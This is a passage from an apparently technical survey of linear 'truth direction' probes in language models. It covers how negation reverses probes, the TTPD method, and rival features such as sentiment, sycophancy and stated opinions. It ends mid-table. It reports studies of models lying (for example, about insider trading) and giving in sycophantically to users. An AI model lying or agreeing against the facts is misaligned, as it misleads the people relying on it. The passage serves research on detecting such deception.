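To separate such mixtures, Ying and colleagues fitted a probe on all domains, deleted its direction from every activation and fitted another, repeating this until they had five broad directions at right angles to one another. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a scenario in which the model lies about insider trading. They then deleted directions that only some domains share and fitted probes on single domains. These probes still classified their own domain accurately but were close to chance on the rest.

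To find directions that work for several types of truth but not all, they erased everything a linear probe could use to predict one type, then fitted new probes on the others. Each new probe still worked perfectly on the type it was fitted on. On other types, some probes still worked and others fell to chance, depending on which type had been erased. Truth directions therefore seem to be shared within overlapping groups of types, rather than dividing cleanly into universal ones and ones specific to a single type.

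Some of the narrow directions may have little to do with truth. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the claims for four of the five truth types, which Ying and colleagues acknowledge could have introduced spurious features. A direction that works only on fictional claims might reflect how Gemini words false statements about fiction.

A probe that succeeds on every domain in its training data may have found a broad direction that is only a sum of domain-specific ones. Suppose that truth in the example appeared only in the second number in dataset A and only in the third in dataset B. The direction (0, 1, 1) would still separate both datasets, although nothing in the activations would represent truth in general.

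Azizian and colleagues found evidence of this. Fitting one probe on all seven tasks worked about as well as adding up the weights of seven separate probes, and both were only slightly worse than using a separate probe for each task. They read this as a sign that the directions are independent, whereas Ying and colleagues treat almost the same observation as proof that a general direction exists. The sum counts as a truth direction if the term covers any direction that separates true from false, but not if a truth direction has to correspond to a single feature that the model computes.

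Testing a probe on a kind of task it wasn't trained on is a better way to distinguish a shared truth direction from a sum of narrow ones, because the sum should fail there. On this test, the evidence for a shared direction is strong for simple statements, moderate for questions with supplied answers (about 70 per cent in LLaMA-2-7B-chat), and weak for the correctness of a model's own answers.

A truth direction can carry over to many datasets without being prominent. When Ying and colleagues plotted the activations of their datasets along the directions of greatest variance, true and false statements were mixed together, so they concluded that truth lies in directions of lower variance. Azizian and colleagues made a two-dimensional map that places similar activations close together, and the points clustered mainly by task and secondarily by whether the answer was right. On a mixed collection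 of texts, a method that returns the most prominent feature would therefore be more likely to find the type of task than the truth.

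## Negation: when the most prominent direction reverses

Probes trained to detect truth can fail when statements are negated, even if the topic stays the same. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023; later published in *Philosophical Studies*) showed this using small neural networks as probes, following a design by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. Levinstein and Herrmann trained the probes on affirmative statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements, using activations from the 60-layer LLaMA 30B at the last word before the full stop. They then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

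| Topic tested | Layer | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, with some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scientific facts | 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| scientific facts | 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| scientific facts | 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| companies | 52 | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |
| companies | 56 | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| companies | 60 | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Five of the six scores in the "Negated" column are lower than that, which means the probes had learned something informative but applied it in reverse. The reversal is partial, since a complete one would turn a score of 82 per cent into 18. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned "some other feature" that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in general.

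### Four versions of each fact

An invented example shows how such a reversal can arise. Each fact appears in four versions, with a true and a false statement in both affirmative and negated form, and each activation consists of three numbers.

| Statement | True? | Unnegated claim true? | Activation | Score on the affirmative axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | (2, 3, 0) | 13 |
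| Paris is in Japan. | no | no | (−2, −3, 0) | −13 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | yes | no | (2, −3, 6) | −5 |
| Paris is not in France. | no | yes | (−2, 3, 6) | 5 |

The first number depends on whether the statement is true, the second on whether the claim would be true without its "not", and the third on whether "not" occurs. In affirmative statements the first two always agree, so a probe trained only on these cannot tell them apart. Its direction, half the difference between the average true and the average false statement, is (2, 3, 0). In negated statements the first two numbers disagree, and because the second has more weight in this direction, the probe scores the false statement above the true one. A more flexible probe would not help, because the training statements contain no evidence about which number indicates truth.

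Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), proposed this account of the failure. They model the activation of statement j in dataset i as approximately

a_ij = μ_i + τ_ij t_G + τ_ij p_i t_P.

Here μ_i is the average activation of the dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative datasets and −1 for negated ones. In the example, the general truth direction t_G is (2, 0, 0) and the polarity-sensitive truth direction t_P is (0, 3, 0). Affirmative true and false statements therefore separate along t_A = t_G + t_P, and negated ones separate along t_N = t_G − t_P. Half the sum of t_A and t_N is t_G, and half their difference, (t_A − t_N)/2, is t_P.

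*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* and Poulis and colleagues both call t_P the polarity direction, a name that is easy to misread. A statement's position along t_P depends on the unnegated claim, not on whether the statement contains "not", so "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have the same position. A constant effect of "not", like the third number in the example, goes into the dataset average μ_i and drops out of t_A and t_N. Models also represent whether a statement is negated. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that probes on the middle layers of several multilingual models could perfectly distinguish negated from affirmative sentences, and that probes trained in one language usually worked well in the other three.

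### How well the general direction works

Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal* reports the two-dimensional pattern in Gemma-7B-Instruct, LLaMA2-13B-chat, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B. The classifier built on this pattern, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), uses simple labelled statements to learn t_G and a direction for whether a statement contains "not". It then fits a logistic regression to the statements' positions along these two directions.

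TTPD classified 94 per cent of simple statements correctly. It detected lies with 95 ± 2 per cent accuracy in 52 realistic scenarios, in which a model generates false answers after being given some context. Ordinary logistic regression reached 79 ± 8 per cent on these scenarios and CCS reached 73 ± 12 per cent. The figures vary between versions of the work. The conference slides of Bürger and colleagues give 93.8 ± 1.5 per cent for the scenarios, while an abstract on the conference website gives 95 per cent for simple statements and 82 per cent for real-world lies.

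The general direction also works in a newer and larger model. *Social Priors* (2026) applied the same estimator to Qwen3-32B, reading layer 49 at the last token. The AUROC along t_G was 1.0 within affirmative statements and within negated ones. The same direction scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 new statements in each of 15 models in a fine-tuning experiment. t_G therefore separates true from false statements whatever their polarity, but these scores don't measure its prominence relative to t_P.

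### What the angle between the two axes reveals

The angle between t_A and t_N does reveal this. Suppose that t_G and t_P are at right angles and have lengths g and p. Then

t_A · t_N = (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = g² − p²,

and both t_A and t_N have squared length g² + p², so

cos(t_A, t_N) = (g² − p²) ÷ (g² + p²).

When the cosine is −1, only t_P is present, and the direction from false to true in negated statements is the opposite of that in affirmative ones. When it is 0, t_G and t_P are equally strong. When it is +1, only t_G is present, and the direction from false to true is the same for both kinds of statement. If there are equal numbers of all four versions, g² and p² are the variances that t_G and t_P contribute, so t_G's share of their combined variance is (1 + cosine) ÷ 2. In the invented example, the cosine is −5/13, so t_G's share is 4/13, or 31 per cent.

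Marks and Tegmark described the same three cases in 2023, without the formula. They suggested that one feature correlates with truth in both datasets while another feature's correlation with truth reverses between them, and argued that the more salient feature determines how the datasets separate. In layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B, the axes for cities and neg_cities are roughly at right angles, so by the formula t_G and t_P are about equally prominent there.

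*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports that the cosine is −0.415 for Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 14 and the last token. This means t_G has about 29 per cent of the combined squared length and t_P has about 71 per cent. The AUROCs on held-out facts are consistent with this split.

| Direction | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| affirmative axis | affirmative facts | 0.981 |
| affirmative axis | negated facts | 0.079 |
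| general direction t_G | negated facts | 0.954 |

t_G's share is 29 per cent only if t_A and t_N are equally long, which makes t_G and t_P perpendicular. If the lengths differ, the share lies between 29 and 50 per cent. t_A · t_N still equals g² − p², so a negative cosine still means that t_P is longer than t_G. There is a hint that the lengths differ. If the scores of affirmative and negated facts followed normal distributions with the same spread, a cosine of −0.415 would turn an AUROC of 0.981 into about 0.19, not 0.079. If a longer t_N accounts for the whole discrepancy, t_G's share is about 32 per cent, so the correction is small.

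The choice of layer may matter more. The study used layer 14 because it performed well on affirmative facts, where t_G and t_P reinforce each other, so this criterion does not favour a layer with a strong t_G.

### A label-free search returns the wrong direction

The same study then ran a label-free search on a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs. Both members of a pair had the same polarity and differed in one content word. The formula predicts what such a search will find. Apart from sign, the difference within a pair is 2t_A if the pair is affirmative and 2t_N if it is negated. The search looks for the leading eigenvector of the average of ddᵀ, where d is the difference. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, and leaving out a constant factor of 4, this average is

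½(t_A t_Aᵀ + t_N t_Nᵀ) = t_G t_Gᵀ + t_P t_Pᵀ.

The cross terms cancel, so if t_G and t_P are at right angles, they are the eigenvectors, with eigenvalues g² and p². The search returns the longer of the two.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading direction closely matched t_P, as expected. At layer 15, its cosine was 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. Mean removal can delete part of the truth signal, but it can't explain this result because the study used the raw differences.

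*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* presents the result as a success because the search recovered a known direction without polarity labels. As a way of finding truth, however, the search fails, because a classifier based on t_P is right about affirmative statements and wrong about negated ones. On an even mixture it scores about 50 per cent, even though t_G is present and accurate. This is the clearest measured case of another direction outranking truth in pair differences, but it comes from one small model and two neighbouring layers.

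### Is the fault in the probe or in the model?

Bao and colleagues dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion. They trained four kinds of probe on final-token activations for affirmative statements about six topics, then tested the probes on the negations of those statements. In Llama-2-7B (layer 12), the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B (layer 13) and Llama-3.1-8B (layer 12), on five in Llama-3.1-70B (layer 33), and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. Since the type of probe made little difference in the more capable models, Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the weaker models, which they say do not represent truth consistently across negation.

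They again counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so this test can be used to compare t_G with t_P. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements points along t_A, and on that axis the average true negated statement scores above the average false one exactly when g² exceeds p². The results therefore suggest that t_P was stronger for every topic in Llama-2-7B and t_G was stronger for most topics in the other models.

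Bao and colleagues are right that a better probe would not have solved the problem, because the relative strength of t_G and t_P is a property of the model's activations. But their relative strength also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues found that t_P dominates in early layers and t_G from the middle layers on, with the two about equal at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A mixed record of four topics out of six is roughly what one would expect near that layer, so it is weak evidence about the model as a whole.

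Bao and colleagues also left TTPD out of their main comparison, arguing that t_A and t_G converge in more capable models. When they tried it on BoolQ in Llama-3.1-8B, its outputs resembled those of a mass-mean probe.

### Three directions from one set of pairs

Schouten and Bloem replicated the two-dimensional account with a different method. They formed all six possible pairs from the four versions of each cities statement, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7B as they do throughout their paper. Truth, the truth of the unnegated claim, and polarity each change in four of the six pairs, so the design favors none of them. They then applied the difference version of their eigenproblem, which ranks directions by contrast consistency, and plotted held-out statements.

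| Eigenvector | What it separates | Corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| first | true from false statements | t_G |
| second | statements whose unnegated claim is true from the rest | t_P |
| third | affirmative from negated statements | the "not" marker |

The replication confirms that t_P and the "not" marker are different directions. It also ranks truth first, whereas Bao and colleagues' results imply that t_P was stronger in the same model at layer 12. The difference in layer could explain this, as could the difference in method, because ranking directions by consistency can give a different order from ranking them by variance. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen to be orthogonal, so the orthogonality that Schouten and Bloem report among the three directions is weak evidence of how the model arranges the features.

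### What the polarity-sensitive direction might represent

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the reversing feature could be "close association". Paris and France are closely associated even in a statement that contains "not", so association tracks truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones. Likelihood reverses in much the same way. *What BERT is not* (2019) describes a 1983 experiment that found a comparable pattern in the N400, an electrical brain response to words that are hard to fit into their context. The response was weaker for "bird" than for "tree" after both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". The participants presumably knew that robins are birds, so a signal that is insensitive to negation can coexist with an understanding of it.

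Alternatively, t_P may represent whether the unnegated claim is true. The model would then first compute whether Paris is in France and apply the "not" afterwards. Bürger and colleagues treat t_P as the exclusive or of truth and negation, but one can equally describe truth as the exclusive or of t_P and negation. The second description fits better with t_P becoming prominent in earlier layers than t_G, although the same order would appear if the model computed association first and truth later.

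The four-version design can't show whether t_P represents association or assent, because in its statements the closely associated pairs are also the ones that make the unnegated claim true. A false statement that joins two closely associated names, such as "France is in Paris", could separate these readings. It should score high along t_P if t_P represents association and low if it represents assent. Association can't explain every reversal, however. Marks and Tegmark found that the true and false statements in larger_than and smaller_than also separate along opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B, and in these datasets a true and a false statement can contain the same two numbers in a different order.

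A similar doubt applies to t_G. A commenter on Bürger's summary asked whether t_G is an elementary feature of the model or a combination of features, some of which might reverse on, say, French text. Bürger replied that the team could not rule out such a combination. The evidence against it is that t_G, learned from simple statements ending in a full stop, also worked on new topics, new types of statement, realistic scenarios and other final tokens such as an exclamation mark.

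### What training on negations repairs

Adding negated statements to the training data gives a labelled probe the evidence it was missing. How much this helps depends on their number. If a fraction q of the training statements are negated, and half of each kind are true, the mass-mean direction is proportional to

(1 − q) t_A + q t_N = t_G + (1 − 2q) t_P.

When the training set has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, t_P cancels and only t_G remains, but a small share of negations hardly reduces the coefficient of t_P. For the test on negated facts, Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies to roughly 16,000 affirmative ones, so q was about 0.03 and the coefficient would fall only from 1 to 0.93. The formula applies only loosely to their probes, which were neural networks, but it offers a simple explanation for why accuracy on negated facts rose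 no higher than 53 to 60 per cent. With the proportions measured in Qwen2.5-1.5B, about three in ten training statements would have to be negations before a mass-mean probe did better than chance on negated facts.

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on cities and neg_cities together, which gave them equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. Average accuracy on other datasets improved, but mostly because the probes did better on negated Spanish translations. The fix is therefore largely specific to negation. If a feature reverses under some other change of wording, the training data would need to include statements with that change too.

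Adding negated pairs can worsen the result of a label-free search. On affirmative pairs alone, the search returns t_A, which classifies at least the affirmative statements correctly. On an even mixture of affirmative and negated pairs, it returns t_P whenever t_P is the longer direction, and overall accuracy falls to chance.

In theory, pairing each statement with its own negation should be a better design. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" differ in truth but share the same unnegated claim, so subtraction removes t_P. Mean removal then deletes the constant effect of "not", which leaves t_G. Marks and Tegmark paired cities with neg_cities in this way for CCS. But in the journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann report that CCS failed on their own negation pairs. Neural-network probes could still detect which statement contained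 the negation, even after normalisation. Linear probes could not, but they found low-loss directions that were unrelated to truth. The derivation considers only three features, and inserting "not" may change others that satisfy the CCS objective just as well as t_G does.

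## Sentiment, agreement and other rivals to truth

The polarity-sensitive direction is closely related to truth, but many rival directions are not. They represent features such as the tone of an answer, the opinion of someone mentioned in the prompt, or a stray word at the end of the text. Some of these features occur naturally in the datasets, and researchers have added others on purpose to test whether label-free methods would find them instead of truth.

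### Good and bad outcomes in COPA

Each COPA question gives a premise and two choices, and asks which choice is the more likely cause or effect. One member of each contrast pair ends in "choice 1" and the other in "choice 2". If one choice is pleasant and the other unpleasant, subtraction and mean removal both leave that difference in place, because the unpleasant choice comes first in some questions and second in others.

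Schouten and Bloem scored COPA examples along the first eigenvector of their difference version (Llama-2-7B, layer 16, answer token) and read those with the most extreme scores to find out what this leading direction represented. The highest-scoring choices described something bad, and the lowest-scoring ones described something good.

| Premise | Bad choice | Good choice | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
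| The smoke alarm went off. (cause?) | I burnt my dinner. (3.06) | I lit a candle. (−2.18) | the bad one |
| The host served dinner to his guests. (effect?) | His guests went hungry. (3.23) | His guests were gracious. (−2.25) | the good one |

The bad choice falls on the same side of the direction in both examples, although it is the right answer in only one. When neither choice is clearly good or bad, the scores are close to zero. For "I pushed the gas pedal", the choices "The car accelerated" and "The car door opened" scored 0.04 and 0.33, even though the right answer is obvious.

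The second eigenvector picks the right answer 70 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the best of 30 CCS runs (68 per cent). Truth therefore probably ranks second on COPA, behind sentiment. However, Schouten and Bloem identified the first eigenvector as sentiment by reading examples, without testing it against sentiment labels, and they needed the truth labels to recognise the second.

### Why review datasets cannot separate truth from sentiment

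In COPA, sentiment and truth often disagree, so the two can be told apart. In the film and product reviews, a label is correct exactly when its tone matches the review's, so this match always agrees with truth. A model might represent the match only because writers tend to keep to one tone, so representing it helps the model predict the next word.

Normalisation does not remove the match between the label word and the review's tone, just as it does not remove other products of the two. The first principal component would therefore have the same high accuracy on Amazon and IMDB at the answer token whether it represented "this label is correct" or "this label fits the mood of the text". A prompt that asked for the opposite of the review's sentiment could separate the two, because the correct label would then not fit the review's mood.

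There is good evidence that models represent sentiment along a direction. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) identified a single sentiment direction and showed that changing activations along it affects what models do. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argued that one direction may not capture sentiment fully, since the difference between positive and negative descriptions of the same event may also depend on how the language is used.

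*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) found a sentiment direction without any positive or negative labels. It used about 450 sentences and the names of nine emotions, and took the direction along which the average activations for each emotion varied most. This direction ran from unpleasant to pleasant because, according to the paper, pleasantness dominates the variance of emotional text. A search for the most prominent feature in such text would therefore tend to find sentiment. The result is weak evidence about sentences on cities or chemistry, where tone hardly varies.

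### Random words and stated opinions

In one experiment on film reviews, Farquhar and colleagues introduced a rival feature by appending "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, after the proposed sentiment. They used final-token activations from layer 30 of Chinchilla, an 80-layer model with 70 billion parameters. The accuracy of CCS and the top-component method in classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. The top-component method and many of the CCS runs instead sorted the pairs by the appended word, some of the CCS runs with 100 per cent accuracy.

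This is a severe test, because the appended word comes exactly where the activation is read. Even so, the word did not always displace truth. On DBpedia, a topic classification task, Chinchilla's first component still corresponded to the right answer and its second to the appended word.

A second experiment used a more realistic rival. The prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and said whether she thought the review was positive or negative. Her opinion was random, yet the label-free methods predicted it rather than the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it took several repetitions in the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction may represent whether the two sentiment words in the prompt are the same, rather than Alice's opinion.

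In a third experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. Worked examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla gave her answer for new texts about companies, while the top-component method mostly gave the right one.

### Normalising within clusters

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to remove such rivals. Subtracting the overall mean does not remove an effect of the label word that depends on something else in the prompt. Suppose the pair difference along some direction is +2 when the prompt ends in "Banana" and −2 when it ends in "Shed". The average over all pairs is 0, so subtracting it changes nothing. The average within the "Banana" pairs is +2, and subtracting it from those pairs removes the rival.

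The method finds the groups by averaging the two activations in each pair, which should cancel out truth, and clustering the averages. It then normalises each cluster separately. The table gives accuracies on film reviews for Mistral-7B, at layer 24 and the final token.

| Added rival | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random word | top-component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
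| random word | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | top-component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Cluster normalisation recovers most of the lost accuracy for the random words. For Alice's opinion, it helps CCS but makes almost no difference to the top-component method. The regression scores show that the activations contained the right answer throughout, so the random words and Alice's opinion were more prominent than the right answer but did not erase it.

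Laurito and colleagues also found that distractions had a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, most CCS probes in Mistral-7B classified the review's sentiment no better than chance, but only a few predicted Alice's opinion. The rest must have tracked something else, so a fall in accuracy alone does not show which rival feature caused it.

The implied opinion did not interfere with the probes. The top-component method classified every text about a company correctly, even after the examples of Alice's wrong answers. Yet the model's own accuracy on these questions fell from 96 to 39 per cent, so an opinion can evidently change a model's output without dominating the pair differences. Laurito and colleagues think model size most likely explains the difference from the earlier result, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B.

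### The 2026 tests

Real datasets rarely contain the word "banana" out of place, so Canavan and colleagues tested rivals to truth more likely to occur in practice. They used the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, without any assistant training, and compared a wider range of methods. Their probes read the last token at the layer where CCS worked best on unmodified maths problems.

| Method | How it labels a claim | Labels it uses |
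|---|---|---|
| zero-shot prompting | compares the model's probabilities for the two answers | none |
| bootstrapped prompting | puts the model's earlier answers into the prompt as examples, and repeats | none |
| CCS and top-component | as described earlier | none |
| easy-to-hard probe | applies a probe fitted on larger_than | easy task only |
| CCS plus easy labels | adds a labelled loss on larger_than to the CCS loss | easy task only |
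| ensembles | combine up to 256 random directions or principal components | none, or easy task only |

The first experiment used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each prompt contained a right and a wrong solution and the claim that the first was more correct than the second. One solution, chosen at random, had an added feature.

| Added feature | What changed | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
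|---|---|---|
| sycophancy | the prompt says that a professor gave the same answer | fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| punctuation | full stops became exclamation marks, for example | stayed within 5 points |
| tense | the solution is in the past or future tense | stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that sycophancy caused the largest drop because it is the most salient of the three features. That is plausible, but a professor's answer is also evidence. Someone who could not solve the problem would reasonably trust the professor, whereas exclamation marks and verb tenses are irrelevant to arithmetic. Part of the drop, especially for the prompting methods, could therefore reflect sensible use of evidence rather than prominence.

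### Political leaning and toxicity

The next two datasets needed no added features. LIAR consists of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labeled for factual correctness and political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated. Canavan and colleagues asked about each property in turn.

| Dataset | Property in the prompt | Property that the labels matched better | Exceptions |
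|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | political leaning | political leaning | none |
| LIAR | factual correctness | political leaning | ensembles of principal components |
| Civil Comments | toxicity | toxicity | none reported |
| Civil Comments | sexual explicitness | toxicity, or both about equally | bootstrapped prompting |

Civil Comments is a collection of comments from a news site. The prompt contained a claim that a comment was toxic, or that it was sexually explicit, and the methods had to classify the claim as true or false.

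The statements stay the same and only the question changes, so the design tests whether the prompt determines which feature a method finds. With either question, the methods usually found political leaning rather than factual correctness. The problem also affected zero-shot prompting and the probe trained on labels from an easier task, so it isn't limited to methods that search for high variance.

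The LIAR result does not show how much of the failure is due to politics, though. Many of these claims depend on details of legislation or statistics that a model with 8 billion parameters may not have learned. Where it hasn't learned the facts, it is unlikely to represent whether a claim is true, so political leaning would have little to displace.

Ensembles of principal components helped on LIAR, which suggests that components the top-component method ignores contained information about correctness. They did not solve the problem on Civil Comments, where only bootstrapped prompting did better. The team also tried giving every probe in an ensemble the same variance, so that the most prominent directions would not dominate the vote. This reduced accuracy on the maths problems with the professor's answer, possibly because equal scaling also amplifies directions that are mostly noise.

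Further rivals to truth appeared in two datasets designed for other purposes. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post on the same experiments, reports poor results at telling safe from malicious sequences of computer commands, and attributes them to features such as answer length. The other dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. In Llama 3.1 70B, CCS separated the maths from the politics, and bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

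### Is agreement separate from truth?

Sycophancy is a rival to truth only if models represent agreement separately from truth. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that Gemma-3 largely does. It compared probes for factual accuracy with probes for keeping to a correct answer when the user objects. The two sets of probe weights had an average cosine similarity of −0.22, and about a third of the 32 most relevant attention heads were the same for both. Shifting activations along the truthful direction made answers more accurate but hardly affected how often the model gave in to the user. Shifting them along the sycophancy direction changed how often the model gave in but hardly affected accuracy.

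*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports contrary evidence. At late layers of six models, the cosine similarity between directions for sycophancy and for lying ranged from 0.44 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 0.73 in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. But shuffled labels also gave high values. In the Llama model, 5 per cent of the shuffles exceeded 0.38, so the real overlap there may be small.

The two results are compatible because lying is different from stating a falsehood. A model that abandons a correct answer is doing something close to lying, so the two directions could both reflect lying without either one tracking whether a statement is true. Agreement isn't a single feature either. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found different directions in Qwen3-30B-Instruct for agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with one who is right, and flattering the user. Most of these results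 come from models with assistant training, which may change how prominent sycophancy is.

### A rough ranking

The table orders the rivals by how consistently they displaced the right answer, taking all of these experiments together.

| Rival | Where it displaced the right answer | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| political leaning | LIAR, with nearly every method | LIAR, with ensembles of principal components |
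| toxicity | Civil Comments, with most methods | Civil Comments, with bootstrapped prompting |
| a stated opinion | reviews, BoolQ and DBpedia in three models; partly in GSM8K | most CCS probes in Mistral-7B did not follow it |
| an appended random word | reviews in Chinchilla, T5-11B and Mistral-7B | DBpedia in Chinchilla; often in T5-FLAN-XXL |
| sentiment of the choices | COPA in Llama-2-7B | factual datasets, where tone hardly varies |
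| an implied opinion | almost half of the CCS runs in Chinchilla | Mistral-7B |
| punctuation | little effect in GSM8K | |
| tense | almost no effect in GSM8K | |

In this ranking, only the order of sycophancy, punctuation and tense comes from a controlled comparison, which used the same model, problems and methods for all three. The top two places are each based on a single dataset, and the toxicity result concerns a competing judgement about the comment rather than a fact about the world.

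The order of the other rivals depends heavily on the dataset and the model. In Chinchilla, a stated opinion displaced the right answer on DBpedia but an appended word did not. In Mistral-7B, the appended word reduced the top-component method's accuracy on film reviews to 0.51, compared with 0.68 for the opinion. The strength of the rival also matters, since Alice's opinion did not displace the right answer in T5-FLAN-XXL until the prompt repeated it. Ranking rivals by prominence alone would require making them equally strong, such as a professor's remark and a row of exclamation marks, and none of these experiments does this.

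### Removing a rival without knowing what it is

One could reply that these results show a problem with the data, which careful researchers can fix. If they know that sentiment competes with truth in COPA, they can write choices with the same tone. They can also delete the opinions in prompts, or balance them within each group before subtracting the mean. This would work for most of the rivals in the table, which is a good reason not to treat the failures as evidence that models lack a truth direction.

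This works only if the researcher knows what the rival feature is. Cluster normalisation doesn't require anyone to name the feature, but the feature must still divide the pairs into recognisable groups. When Canavan and colleagues tried it on the maths problems with the professor's answer, it did not appreciably improve either CCS or the top-component method, probably because the professor gives a different number in every problem. The pairs share a relation between that number and one of the solutions, which may not produce clusters as clear as those for "Banana" and "Shed".

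Inspecting the leading directions can also reveal a feature that competes with truth, as it did in COPA, where any reader can see that going hungry is worse than being gracious. But label-free methods are meant for questions that people cannot answer, and the competing features in those questions may be as hard to recognise as the answers.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the features that behave like truth are few enough for researchers to list them all and pick out the right one. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the truth.

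## Likelihood, plausibility and common belief as rivals to truth

Text prediction directly rewards a language model for representing how likely a statement is, but only indirectly for representing whether it is true. For most simple facts, the true statement is also the likely one. For example, people write that Paris is in France far more often than that it is in Japan. A probe that separates true from false statements about such facts could therefore be detecting either truth or likelihood.

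Representing truth can also help a language model predict text indirectly, because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text with this property. The network memorised individual facts within a few training steps. Over a longer period it learned to separate true from false linearly, and its predictions of later tokens improved. Experiments on pretrained language models supported this account. Information about whether a passage is truthful helps predict only what comes next in it, whereas likelihood matters at every token, so one might expect likelihood to be more prominent.

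### Where truth and probability disagree

LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in", although "France" makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability this model assigns to it. With equal numbers of true and false statements, a correlation of r puts the two group averages 2r ÷ √(1 − r²) standard deviations apart. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, this gap determines the AUROC of a classifier that uses only log probability.

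| Dataset | Correlation of truth with log probability | Implied AUROC of log probability alone |
|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| sp_en_trans | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| neg_cities | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| sp_en_trans, negated | −0.89 | 0.00 |

A probe that detected likelihood would look like an excellent truth probe on cities or sp_en_trans, but on the negated translations it would score almost every false statement above almost every true one. Garg's comparison with text-only floors showed that mass-mean probes fitted on cities and neg_cities together classified almost all of the negated translations correctly in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, so those probes can't have been detecting likelihood.

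Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes on likelihood and tested them on truth. For a dataset called likely, LLaMA-13B generated 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending in either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. One of the unlikely passages is a programmer's question that ends at "I have installed python 3.7 together". The labels have nothing to do with facts, so a probe fitted on them can learn likelihood but not truth. These probes were accurate on sp_en_trans but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements are less likely than false ones.

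These results rule out probability alone as an explanation of the truth direction in LLaMA-2, but the direction could still mix truth with probability. Nothing prevents a probe fitted only on affirmative statements from using likelihood, and it may depend on it heavily. The two datasets with reported negative correlations both contain the word "not", so a feature that combined likelihood with negation (likely without "not", or unlikely with it) would pass the test as well as truth does. Shifting activations along the likelihood direction also changes some of the model's true-or-false answers.

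*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) reuses the "likely" dataset on Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 12. Its mass-mean probes transferred better to truth datasets when fitted on "centroids", which describe the mapping applied to an input by part of the layer, than when fitted on ordinary activations. The paper concludes that centroids capture the act of producing a truthful statement. A more mundane explanation is that centroid probes are better at detecting likelihood, which also makes them better at detecting truth wherever true statements are the likely ones.

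### Plausibility is more than probability

The last token of a passage can be unlikely because of grammar or style, which has little to do with whether a claim is believable. Models also represent how plausible the described event is. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared sentences about probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, such as baking a cake inside a freezer (impossible) or inside a sigh (inconceivable). For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences between the model's activations at the full stops of matched sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the resulting directions sorted sentences from other datasets at least as accurately as total sentence probability did, and often much more accurately.

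They then used the directions to predict whether people would call an event possible. The examples below come from Gemma-2-9B.

| Event | Share of people answering "possible" | Predicted from plausibility directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
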